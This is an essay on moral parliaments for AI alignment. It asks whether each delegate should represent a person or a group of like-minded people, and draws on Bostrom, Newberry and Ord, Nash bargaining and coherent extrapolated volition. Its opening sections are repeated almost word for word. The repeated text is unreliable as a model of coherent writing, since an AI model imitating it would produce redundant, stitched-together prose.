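# Individuating value systems into delegates: one per person or one per group of like-minded people

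## What a delegate represents in a moral parliament

A moral parliament is a procedure for making decisions when there is disagreement about values. Delegates representing the different values bargain and vote, and their agreement determines the decision. The delegates may be real negotiators, or a computer may work out what such negotiators would agree to. Philosophers first used the idea for a single person who cannot decide which moral theory is right. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied it to cases where many people want different things from one powerful system.

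Each delegate pursues one value system, meaning what a person or group wants and how much each want counts against the others. Before the delegates can bargain, a designer has to decide whom each one represents. The obvious option is one delegate per person, but since many people want much the same things, the designer could instead give one delegate to each group of like-minded people. This choice can change the decisions reached for the same population. It is still open partly because delegates have not always represented the same sort of thing.

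### Delegates for moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described the procedure in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, in which he asked how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose a person is torn between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts total happiness and one that counts average happiness. An action might add 5 units to the total and take 2 off the average, for instance by creating a new person who is happy, but less happy than the people already alive. Bostrom found it hard to see how to combine the two figures, and harder still once theories of duty or virtue are included.

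Bostrom, who was developing the idea with his colleague Toby Ord, suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to the probability that the person gives it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who is 90 percent egoist and 10 percent utilitarian would mostly live for themselves, but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else to get it. Bostrom offered this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and said it left a good deal undetermined.

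The full statement came twelve years later in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021), which uses the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She divides her credence (degree of belief) among four views: 40 percent on a view that only human welfare counts, 30 percent on one that adds vertebrates such as pigs, 10 percent on one that adds all animals, including clams, and 20 percent on a flat rule against eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. If Kira follows the single theory she finds most credible, she eats the pie, although she thinks it 60 percent likely that eating it is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible, but she ignores how serious the mistake would be if clams do matter.

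Her parliament has groups of 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a rule called proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under ordinary voting, a group with 51 of 100 seats wins every ballot and never needs to negotiate. Under proportional chances voting, the other 49 delegates keep a 49 percent chance of getting their way, so the majority has a reason to offer them something.

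Suppose that nobody bargains in Kira's case and that the delegates for the pork rule all vote for linguine. The pie then has a 40 percent chance of winning, though 60 delegates strongly oppose it. The 10 delegates for all animals strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the curry, and Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on it. This is a judgement, because we know which dishes each view permits but have no numbers for how strongly its delegates object.

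A lottery can select an option that almost everyone rejects. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord keep this approach, but concede that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. This hardly matters if one person is imagining the parliament, because they can imagine delegates who don't know the real rule. It matters much more if the delegates stand for actual people who can read the rules.

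The fixed number of seats also does some work. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being would swamp any method that multiplies credence by stakes and adds up the results. In the parliament its delegates can spend their few votes on insects, but they get no extra votes for caring a great deal. (How to count the theories in the first place is a matter of dispute, since utilitarianism alone comes in many variants.)

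### Delegates for persons

Five years before Bostrom's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed an aim for a very powerful AI that called for something like a parliament, though he did not yet have one. The proposal starts from a person's volition. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the sense that matters he wants box B. His extrapolated volition is what he would want if he were better informed and more reflective, and Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act where the extrapolated volitions of humankind cohere. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might prevail over a muddled, minor preference held by 60 percent, so coherence is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky's definition lists factors that should raise or lower coherence, including the number of people who share a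 preference, how strongly they feel it and how clear it is, but it doesn't specify how to trade one factor against another.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a website of explanations about AI alignment and mathematics, cites Bostrom's parliamentary model as a way for people to trade with one another. Those who care intensely about one decision can use much of their limited influence on it. A vegan would therefore not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals in a world of such plenty, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. The delegates, which originally represented theories that one person half believes, here represent living people with their own wants.

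The same article describes a limit to this protection. Suppose that 90 percent of people would, even after reflection, want to own artificial beings as slaves, and would want it enough to use their own influence to get it. The 10 percent who object would then lose. A parliament therefore protects a minority only when the majority doesn't care strongly about getting the harmful thing. The outcome also depends on what happens if negotiations fail, and a later note in the article warns against making the starting point a lottery that might give all power to one hostile delegate.

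The decision-maker's credences set the number of seats for each moral theory, but no degree of belief can set the number when delegates represent people. Arbital gives every living person equal weight because this is a simple line to draw and includes everyone in the current political process. One commenter there was unconvinced, noting that a rich person might argue for weights that follow present influence, and someone concerned with history might want to count everyone who has ever lived. The commenter added that if the purpose is to avoid a fight over the AI, it is odd to strip nearly every researcher, investor and regulator of most of their current influence, and more natural to give each person enough that they have no reason to defect. Whichever weighting is right, equal weight is a premise about fairness that needs an argument.

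## What a delegate represents in a moral parliament

A moral parliament is a procedure for making decisions when there is disagreement about values. Delegates for the different values bargain and vote, and their agreement determines the outcome. The delegates may be real negotiators, or a computer may work out what such negotiators would agree to. Philosophers first used the idea for a single person who cannot decide which moral theory is right. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied it to cases where many people want different things from one powerful system.

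Each delegate pursues one value system, meaning what a person or group wants and how much each want counts against the others. Someone therefore has to choose the delegates before bargaining can start. The obvious choice is one delegate per person, but many people want much the same things, so a designer could instead give each group of like-minded people a single delegate. The same population can end up with different decisions depending on which option the designer picks. The choice is still open partly because delegates have not always represented the same sort of thing in the history of the procedure.

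### Delegates for moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), which asked how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Someone might be torn between two forms of utilitarianism, one counting total happiness and the other average happiness. An action could add 5 units to the total but take 2 off the average, for instance by creating a person who is happy, but less happy than the people already alive. Bostrom found it hard to see how to combine the two figures, and harder still to include theories of duty or virtue.

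Bostrom, who was developing the idea with his colleague Toby Ord, suggested imagining that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to the probability a person gives it. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who gives egoism a 90 percent probability and utilitarianism 10 percent would mostly live for themselves, but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else to get it. Bostrom said the metaphor seemed roughly right but left a good deal undetermined.

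Twelve years later, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gave a fuller statement, using the case of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her credence, or degree of belief, is split among four views: 40 percent on a view that only human welfare counts, 30 percent on one that adds vertebrates such as pigs, 10 percent on one that adds all animals, including clams, and 20 percent on a flat rule against eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. If Kira follows the single theory she finds most credible, she eats the pie, although she thinks it 60 percent likely that eating it is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which she thinks has a 50 percent chance of being permissible, but this ignores how serious the mistake would be if clams do matter.

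Her parliament has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a rule called proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate. They may trade votes on different motions, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under ordinary voting, a group with 51 of 100 seats wins every ballot and never needs to negotiate. Proportional chances voting gives the other 49 delegates a 49 percent chance of getting their way, so the majority has a reason to offer them something.

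Suppose that in Kira's case nobody bargains and the delegates for the pork rule all vote for linguine. The pie then has a 40 percent chance of winning, and 60 delegates strongly oppose it. The 10 delegates for all animals strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the curry, and Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly choose it. This is a judgement rather than a derivation, because the case specifies which dishes each view permits but doesn't quantify the strength of any objection.

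A lottery can select an option that almost everyone rejects. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord keep this rule but concede that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. This hardly matters when one person imagines the parliament, because that person can also imagine that the delegates don't know the real rule, but it matters much more when the delegates represent actual people who can read the rules.

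The fixed number of seats also does some work. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being could swamp any method that multiplies credence by stakes and adds up the results. In the parliament its delegates can spend their few votes on insects, but they get no extra votes for caring a great deal. (How to count the theories in the first place is a matter of dispute, since utilitarianism alone comes in many variants.)

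### Delegates for persons

Five years before Bostrom's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an aim for a very powerful AI that called for something like a parliament, which he did not yet have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI should act where the extrapolated volitions of humankind cohere. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed and more reflective. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might override a muddled, minor preference of 60 percent, so the proposal differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky lists factors that should raise or lower coherence, including how many people share a preference and how strongly they feel about it, but he doesn't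 specify how to weigh these factors against each other.

The parliament provided a way to trade influence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article that sets out Yudkowsky's proposal at length, cites Bostrom's model as a way for those who care intensely about one decision to use a large part of their limited influence on it. On that view, a vegan doesn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such an AI, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. The delegates, who originally represented theories that one person half believes, here represent living people with their own wants.

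According to the same article, a parliament protects a minority from an indifferent majority, but not from one that strongly wants the harmful thing. Suppose that 90 percent of people would, even after reflection, want to own artificial beings as slaves, and would get so much out of it that they would spend their influence on it too. The 10 percent who object would then lose. The outcome also depends on what happens if talks fail, and a 2023 note in the article warns against using a lottery as the fallback if it might give all power to one hostile delegate.

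The number of seats for a moral theory depends on the decision-maker's credence in it, but credences can't determine how many seats a person should get. Arbital gives every living person equal weight because this is a simple line to draw and includes everyone in the current political process. One commenter there objected that a rich person might argue for weights that follow present influence, and a more old-fashioned person might want to count everyone who has ever lived. The commenter added that if the purpose is to avoid a fight over the AI, equal weights take away much of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and it would be more natural to give each person enough weight that they have no reason to defect. Either way, equal weighting is a premise about fairness that needs an argument.

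Delegates can also represent something smaller than a person. In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article about extrapolating one individual's volition, a commenter recommended Bostrom's parliament for reaching one coherent answer when a person has several possible volitions. Another asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts a parliament of humans as settling how to compare different people's welfare.

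A delegate can also represent a group of people. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lists several AI researchers who have used methods for moral uncertainty to combine the values of groups within a society. Each group takes the place of a moral theory, and if its share of the population replaces credence, the arithmetic stays the same. The justification does not carry over so easily. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, treat handling moral uncertainty and combining a society's values as separate tasks. They argue that a designer who replaces moral theory with society's collective views only moves the moral choices, often to where they are harder to see. Seth Baum (2020) divides those choices into whose views count, how to identify them and how to combine them. Drawing up a list of delegates can involve the third choice as well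 as the first, because giving several people one delegate partly combines their views before the bargaining starts.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Neither Bostrom nor Newberry and Ord gave a formula for where the bargaining ends. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, supplied one from economics. A bargaining problem, in the compact definition of *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), consists of a set of possible outcomes, each written as a list of utilities with one number for each party, and a disagreement point, which is the list of utilities that holds if the parties reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the version with weights, in which each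 gain carries an exponent. Because a logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, maximising that product is the same as maximising a sum:

maximise Σ wᵢ ln(uᵢ − dᵢ)

Here uᵢ is delegate i's utility under the outcome, dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is the credence in a theory if the delegate represents a theory, or whatever weight the designer thinks a person should have if it represents a person.

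The logarithm measures gains proportionally. Raising a delegate's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the sum as raising an equally weighted delegate's gain from 0.4 to 0.8, and the sum falls without limit as any delegate's gain approaches zero. The choice of outcome also doesn't depend on the units in which each delegate measures utility. If one delegate doubles every utility it reports, its gain doubles and the sum rises by wᵢ ln 2 for every outcome, so the same outcome still ranks first. Delegates therefore can't gain influence by reporting bigger numbers, and the formula doesn't require comparing one person's unit of utility with another's.

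The disagreement point, which is what each delegate gets without a deal, can matter as much as the weights. Suppose two delegates of equal weight divide a budget of 1, and each one's utility equals the share it receives. If neither would get anything without a deal, they take half each. If the first would keep 0.2 without a deal, the solution equalises their gains above the disagreement point, and the split becomes 0.6 to 0.4. There is no fact about what would happen without a deal between moral theories, as there often is between people, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the point open and discuss several candidates, such as the worst available outcome for every party or the result of doing nothing.

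Bargaining works best when the parties can settle several issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman, Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a sum of money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help the homeless. She splits her credence evenly between two theories. Under the first, killing the one person is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. Under the second, killing is much worse than letting die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. If Jenny makes the choices separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each, and with the utilities in their example the expected score is 0 under both theories. If she makes them together, each theory is overruled only on the issue where it has less at stake. She kills nobody and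 gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this sensitivity to how the decisions are grouped as a fault, and they tentatively prefer a version of the rival method, which weights each theory's valuations by credence and adds them up.

The two methods differ most clearly in how they divide a sum of money. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a donor with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. Each theory counts a dollar to its own cause as five times as good as a dollar to the other. Adding up gives all the money to health, because each dollar adds more to the weighted total there than it would if given to the other cause. The Nash solution splits the money 60 to 40, provided that utility rises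 linearly with money and that the disagreement point is either the worst outcome for each side or a weighted lottery between them. Lloyd points out that the proportional split often fails when utility is not linear. For example, if the health delegate's utility is the square root of its share, the other's utility equals its share, and gains are measured from zero, health receives only 3/7 of the money, or about 43 percent, despite its 60 percent weight.

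*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides some evidence about which method people find more reasonable. Online participants chose the best compromise among three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, while another cuts it by $51 for everybody. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has a much larger product. When the two methods gave different answers, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The methods gave different answers in only 162 of the 19,657 simplest scenarios, but in about 17 percent of scenarios with randomly drawn benefits. The parties were ready-made groups, with each group's size as the exponent, so the finding supports the product formula but has no bearing on who should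 count as a party.

### Ten people and one budget

To see the effect of the list, suppose ten people share an AI system that must divide a budget of 1 among four causes. Four of them want poverty relief, three want to protect wilderness, two want disease research and one wants to preserve sacred sites. Each person's utility is the share of the budget that goes to their own cause. If they fail to agree, the AI spends nothing, so the disagreement point is zero for everyone.

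Give each person one delegate with a weight of 1, and call the four shares x₁ to x₄ in the order above. The four supporters of poverty relief all have the utility x₁, so they contribute 4 ln x₁ to the sum, and the whole problem is to

maximise 4 ln x₁ + 3 ln x₂ + 2 ln x₃ + ln x₄, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1.

At the best division, a tiny extra amount of money must add the same amount to the sum wherever it goes, since otherwise moving some money would increase the sum. The slope of 4 ln x₁ is 4/x₁, and the other terms' slopes follow the same pattern, so 4/x₁ = 3/x₂ = 2/x₃ = 1/x₄. If we call this common value k, the shares are 4/k, 3/k, 2/k and 1/k. They add up to 10/k, which must equal 1, so k is 10.

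| Cause | People | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty relief | 4 | 0.4 |
| Wilderness | 3 | 0.3 |
| Disease research | 2 | 0.2 |
| Sacred sites | 1 | 0.1 |

Moving money away from this division lowers the product of utilities. If 0.05 moves from sacred sites to poverty relief, four people go from 0.4 to 0.45, which multiplies the product by 1.125⁴, or about 1.6. One person goes from 0.1 to 0.05, which multiplies it by 0.5. The product falls by about a fifth, so the single supporter of sacred sites keeps the full tenth. Maximizing the sum of utilities would give everything to poverty relief, for a total of 4 compared with 3 under the Nash division, and would leave six people with nothing.

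Proportional chances voting gives the same figures. If every delegate votes for their own cause, poverty relief has a 40 percent chance of getting the whole budget, wilderness 30 percent, and so on, so each person's expected utility equals the share in the table. The Nash solution gives the split directly, but under proportional chances voting the delegates have no reason to make a deal, because with linear utilities none of them strictly prefers the certain split to the lottery. If the largest group then wins the vote, as in Bostrom's trick, poverty relief gets the whole budget.

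Each person in this example controls a tenth of the budget. If one supporter of poverty relief switched to wilderness, poverty relief's share would fall to 0.3 and wilderness's would rise to 0.4, reversing their order. These shares depend on counting the ten people individually. But poverty relief and disease research both spend money on people in need, so someone sorting the ten by their values might well put the six supporters of those causes in one group. Should those six share one delegate?

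## Choosing between persons and value groups as the unit

Suppose the six supporters of poverty relief and disease research shared one delegate with enough weight that they lost no influence by merging. The designer would still need a reason to prefer that delegate to six separate ones. There are good reasons for both arrangements, but people who disagree about the unit often want the parliament for different purposes.

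### The case for persons

If each person has a delegate, everyone has equal standing, and nobody needs to examine people's values to compile the list of delegates. The list is also easy to keep up to date. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public web platform where AI agents deliberate for individual users, and the collective result can change as the users' views do. When someone changes their mind, only their agent needs new instructions. In a parliament of groups, that person would have to move to another group, and the designer would have to recalculate the values and weights of both groups.

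However, a list of living people leaves out animals. In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, an essay in favour of AI that benefits all sentient beings, one commenter thought it not entirely fair for humans to be the only source of values. Another replied that the list is based on whose cooperation the project needs, not on moral worth. Arbital also relies on people who care about animals to protect animals' interests, and calls it reasonable that those people should have to use some of their influence to do this if most others don't share their concern.

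The need for cooperation is also central to Arbital's argument for counting everyone equally. Suppose Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions to conflict. Until someone computes those volitions, Alice can persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow hers instead of Bob's only if she can show that hers is more likely to agree with theirs. Otherwise, they may as well all agree to include everybody. Equal weight for all living people would then be a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Partly to keep the rule simple, Arbital also counts young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no say over AI now.

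The commenter who suggested weights that follow present influence doubted that any line is so obvious, since someone with many children, for example, might want to count future generations. A fair-minded person who became dictator of the world tomorrow could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people would justifiably object to either. A sceptic in the *Moral Alignment* discussion knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighting everyone in the world equally, and expected a deal among a few powerful people, some of them representing nations. The reply was that very unequal terms would probably set off a ruinous race to control the AI, and that simple principles are easier to check in an AI's instructions.

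This dispute is mostly about weights. Neither side proposes delegates for value systems, and rivals who want terms they can check would agree more easily on a list of people than on a method of sorting people by their values. The argument from simplicity therefore favours persons over value groups even if equal weighting fails. Arbital itself departs from equal weights when it suggests letting the project's contributors, weighted by what they contributed, veto the result. Counting by person would also need a further rule if people could copy themselves. *After Alignment*, by RogerDearnaley and Herd, discusses one that gives uploaded minds one vote per original human.

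A separate delegate also protects interests that only one person has. Suppose one of the six lives in a valley where the AI could build a reservoir. Without a deal, each of the six has a utility of 0.3. The reservoir would raise five of them to 0.4 and lower the valley's resident to 0. Their average would rise to 0.33, so a shared delegate that pursues the average would support the plan. If the resident had her own delegate, the plan would leave that delegate below its disagreement point, so it would reject the plan unless the others compensated her. A designer could instead instruct the shared delegate to protect each member's home. That would help, but a delegate that must keep track of every member's private interests does much of what six separate delegates would do.

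Finally, a list of persons doesn't require anyone to decide where one value system ends and another begins. Suppose the designer instead gives each of the four causes a delegate of equal weight, so that each cause gets a quarter of the budget. If the designer then splits poverty relief into urban and rural relief, there are five delegates with a fifth each, and poverty relief as a whole rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Whoever draws up the list can move money by splitting or merging causes. Weighting each group by its number of members removes this effect, because two relief groups of two people each would have the same total weight as one group of four, but it requires the designer to count people again.

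### The case for groups

The simplest argument for groups is that most people's delegates would duplicate one another. In the example of the ten people, one delegate with a weight of 4 could replace the separate delegates of the four supporters of poverty relief without changing the sum. With billions of people, there would be vastly more duplication.

People who agree on one question may disagree on the next. The gains from bargaining come largely from settling several issues together, and each new issue can split a group. With 33 yes-or-no questions, there are about 8.6 billion possible sets of answers, more than the number of people alive. People's answers are correlated, so few people or none would hold most of these combinations. Even so, groups that suit a single budget decision might not suit a parliament with a long agenda.

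A better argument concerns how values are measured. Systems that learn people's values often show them pairs of outcomes and infer from their choices how much weight they give each consideration. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues compare three earlier systems. One, for distributing food from a food bank, learns a model of each participant and lets the models vote. Another, for decisions by self-driving cars, learns individual models and then combines them into one. A third, for matching kidney donors with patients, pools participants' judgements without modelling individuals. In the food bank project, models learned from participants' choices predicted their later choices better than models the participants had specified themselves, and participants preferred the learned ones, which suggests that people don't report their own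 values reliably.

Pooling people's answers reduces the error in measuring their values, but only if the members of the group are alike. Suppose a survey places each person on a 100-point scale between two causes, with a typical error of 20 points. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 people has a typical error of only 2 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If members typically differ from their group's true average by 5 points, the measured average will typically be about 5.4 points from a given member's real position, compared with 20 for that member's own answer. If they differ by 30 points, the member's own answer is the better guide. A supporter of one delegate per person can also use the group's average to correct the estimate of each member's values while keeping the delegates separate.

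This correction is less helpful when errors affect how many people seem to hold a view. Suppose 5 people in 100 support one cause, the other 95 support another, and the survey misreads one person in ten. On average it will correctly identify 4.5 of the 5 and mistake 9.5 of the others for supporters, so the small cause will appear to have 14 supporters. One delegate per person, with utilities linear in money, would give it 14 percent of the budget. A designer who knows the error rate can work back to the true total of 5 but can't tell which of the 14 people the survey misread, so the group's size is easier to get right than each person's views.

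Supporters of groups also argue that billions of negotiators could never reach an agreement. Ten delegates form 45 pairs, while eight billion form about 32 billion billion. This is a serious problem if the delegates have to talk, as they do before a proportional chances vote. It's much less serious for the Nash solution, which requires no conversation. A computer has to find the outcome that maximises a sum with one term per person, and identical terms can be combined. Learning what eight billion people want would probably be harder than this calculation.

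Having many delegates causes another difficulty when each controls its own resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* warns against highly fragmented government because people who value a shared moral good would each prefer that others paid for it. Suppose 100 people have one unit of money each. A unit is worth 1 to its owner if spent privately, and 0.05 to each of the 100 if spent on the shared good. Everyone spends privately and gets 1, although they would each get 5 if they all contributed. A single delegate controlling all 100 units would fund the shared good.

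Forethought was writing about governments, and the parallel with delegates holds only under some rules. One is what Clatterbuck and colleagues call Moral Marketplace, which gives each worldview a proportional share of the budget to spend as it likes. A binding agreement prevents free-riding, because nobody can keep their own share of the money while the others pay. The 100 people could therefore have separate delegates and still fund the shared good if the parliament decides for all of them at once.

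### Fairness and uncertainty

The remaining argument for groups is that a parliament meant to discover the right values should represent each serious view, however few people hold it. Discovering the right values is a different aim from treating people fairly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) includes both aims in one proposal, first describing an AI that simulates a parliament of stakeholders with different values, and then giving the delegates to moral theories instead, as Bostrom did. The two parliaments could have very different members, because a theory with few followers might be more likely to be true than a popular one.

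The number of people who hold a view matters for both aims, for different reasons. Suppose five people consider whether an act is wrong, with no reason beforehand to favour either answer, and each has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly. Four say it is and one says it isn't. If they judged independently, the probability that the act is wrong is about 77 percent. If the four simply repeated the opinion of one teacher, who is no more reliable than they are, their agreement counts as one judgement against one, and the probability is 50 percent. In that case, a parliament meant to find out what is right has reason to give the four a single delegate. That reason doesn't apply to a parliament meant to treat people fairly, because all four will have to live with the decision, wherever they got their opinions.

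Giving each person a delegate can also leave out views that nobody holds yet. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that permanently fixing a moral system in AI systems would be a mistake even if everyone agreed on it tomorrow. Arbital illustrates the same danger with ancient Greeks who program an AI with their own values, including glorious death in battle. Its remedy is to extrapolate each person's volition, which keeps the person as the unit and could bring better values into the parliament through the people already represented there. This depends on extrapolation working well, and an uncertain designer might still want a delegate for a view that the extrapolation had missed.

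One problem with giving delegates to views is that somebody has to decide how likely each view is to be correct. An individual deciding how to live can use their own credences, but no single person's credences have that authority when a parliament decides for everyone. A designer could ask all the people affected for their credences and average them. If ten people each spread 100 points over the available views, for example, each person contributes a tenth of the total. The delegates then represent views, but their weights are set by counting each person's credences equally.

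Fairness is a reason to give each person a delegate, or at least to weight delegates by how many people they represent. Uncertainty about what is right is instead a reason to give each distinct view a delegate, weighted by how credible the view is. A group of people with the same values can be seen as several persons or as one view, so a designer can easily mistake a reason for one kind of parliament for a reason for the other.

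### The Moral Parliament Tool's two readings

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that accommodates both aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a healthcare version in which each worldview is a set of numbers, such as the weights given to children, adults and the elderly, or to present and future people. Experts separately judge how much each project benefits these groups. The tool combines the weights with these judgements to calculate each project's value under each worldview, then applies one of eight decision methods.

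In the main example, six hypothetical participants, each with their own worldview, must divide a grant for fighting COVID-19 among five projects. They include a utilitarian, a libertarian, and a "social engineer" who wants to transform healthcare to benefit future societies. Maximising the weighted sum of utilities gives the whole grant to vaccine research, because the social engineer and the utilitarian favour it so strongly. Under Moral Marketplace, each worldview controls a sixth of the grant, and the money goes to several projects. When Clatterbuck and colleagues add more social engineers and utilitarians, nearly all the methods favour vaccine research, though the bargaining methods are more resistant to the change.

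The additional delegates could be more people who share a worldview. But a user can also fill the parliament alone, in which case more delegates for a worldview mean that the user finds it more credible. The original six delegates might thus represent six people, or one person who gives each worldview a credence of one sixth. The calculation is identical. (Someone torn between two worldviews can also have a delegate for each, provided that every other participant gets two as well. Otherwise that person would hold two seats out of seven instead of two out of twelve.)

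Whether the delegates represent different people or one person's credences affects which methods make sense. Maximin, one of the eight methods, chooses the allocation with the highest utility for the least satisfied worldview, regardless of how many delegates that worldview has. This can protect a person whom the others would leave with almost nothing, but if the delegates represent one person's credences, it gives a theory that the person considers 1 percent likely as much protection as one they consider 90 percent likely. Another method, My Favorite Theory, chooses whatever the most popular worldview prefers. For one person, this means acting on a best guess, but in a population it lets the largest group decide for everyone, and that group may be quite small.

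How users enter their values also affects the unit. Users who choose the same ready-made worldview from a menu are grouped by default, while those who set the numbers themselves will nearly all have different worldviews. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that a menu of established moral theories would be too coarse to capture people's more individual views.

Counting two similar worldviews as one can greatly change the outcome. In the COVID-19 example, My Favorite Theory gives no result because all six worldviews have equal representation. Two of them, the social engineer and the utilitarian, have the same numbers on three of the tool's six dimensions, including the ages of the people who benefit. If the designer classed these two as variants of a single worldview with two delegates, that worldview would be the most popular, and vaccine research would probably get the entire grant, even though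 the participants' preferences would not have changed.

### The same dispute about moral theories

Philosophers have debated this problem in work on how one person should handle moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90 percent credence in utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism, the view that one should pursue one's own interests. This person then divides the 90 percent equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism, so each has 9 percent. Egoism now has the most credence, so My Favourite Theory recommends it. My Favourite Theory may therefore require an act that the person is 90 percent sure is wrong, even when they are 90 percent sure that another option is permissible.

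In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how a small discovery can reverse what the rule permits. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism that permits the killing and 40 percent in a theory that forbids it, so her favourite theory permits it. She then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different theories, and gives each 30 percent. Both permit the killing, but the theory that forbids it is now her favourite, so any defender of the rule needs a principled way to count theories.

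Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman offered a criterion in a 2014 article, *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord quote it as saying that two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism would count as one if she were certain that they would prescribe the same thing in every choice she'll face. This criterion is not arbitrary, but it is very strict, because even a small chance of the theories differing once makes them distinct.

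MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that if theories count separately whenever they disagree about any case, a real person's favourite theory would have a tiny share of their credence. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit that is unequally distributed and a slightly smaller one that is equally distributed. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but is unsure exactly how much. She has 1 percent credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2 percent in utilitarianism. The versions disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. All 98 forbid the unequal option, yet My Favourite Theory recommends it because utilitarianism has the highest credence of any single theory.

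In unpublished work, Gustafsson replied that this objection relies on the principle that a conscientious person wouldn't choose an option that is almost certainly wrong over one that is almost certainly right. He argued that following this principle can lead to a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative. For example, suppose someone has equal credence in 100 theories and makes 100 choices. Each choice is good by 1 unit according to 99 of the theories and bad by 200 units according to the remaining one, which is a different theory each time. Each choice is almost certainly right on its own, but according to every theory, the whole series is worse than doing nothing by 101 units.

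MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that their objection doesn't depend on the principle. Their own view, that one should maximise expected value across theories, is inconsistent with the principle, because a small chance of a terrible wrong can outweigh near certainty. They add that whether someone ends up with a bad series of choices depends on whether that person should look ahead and plan the whole series. The reply seems enough to save the example of Tracy, whose case is hard to accept whatever general principle explains it. Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament can also produce bad series of choices if it makes decisions one at a time.

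Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion would be even less useful for grouping people. Two people would belong to the same group only if they were certain never to disagree about any decision before the parliament, so on a long agenda almost everyone would be in a group of one. A looser criterion would allow larger groups, but the designer would have to choose how much disagreement to tolerate.

Newberry and Ord think a parliament avoids the problem because "delegates can vote as 'individuals'". If ten varieties of utilitarianism agree about the choice at hand, their preferred option gets 90 votes whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or each variety has 9. Newberry and Ord describe My Favourite Theory as a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Unlike counting individual votes, that rule requires someone to sort the delegates into parties.

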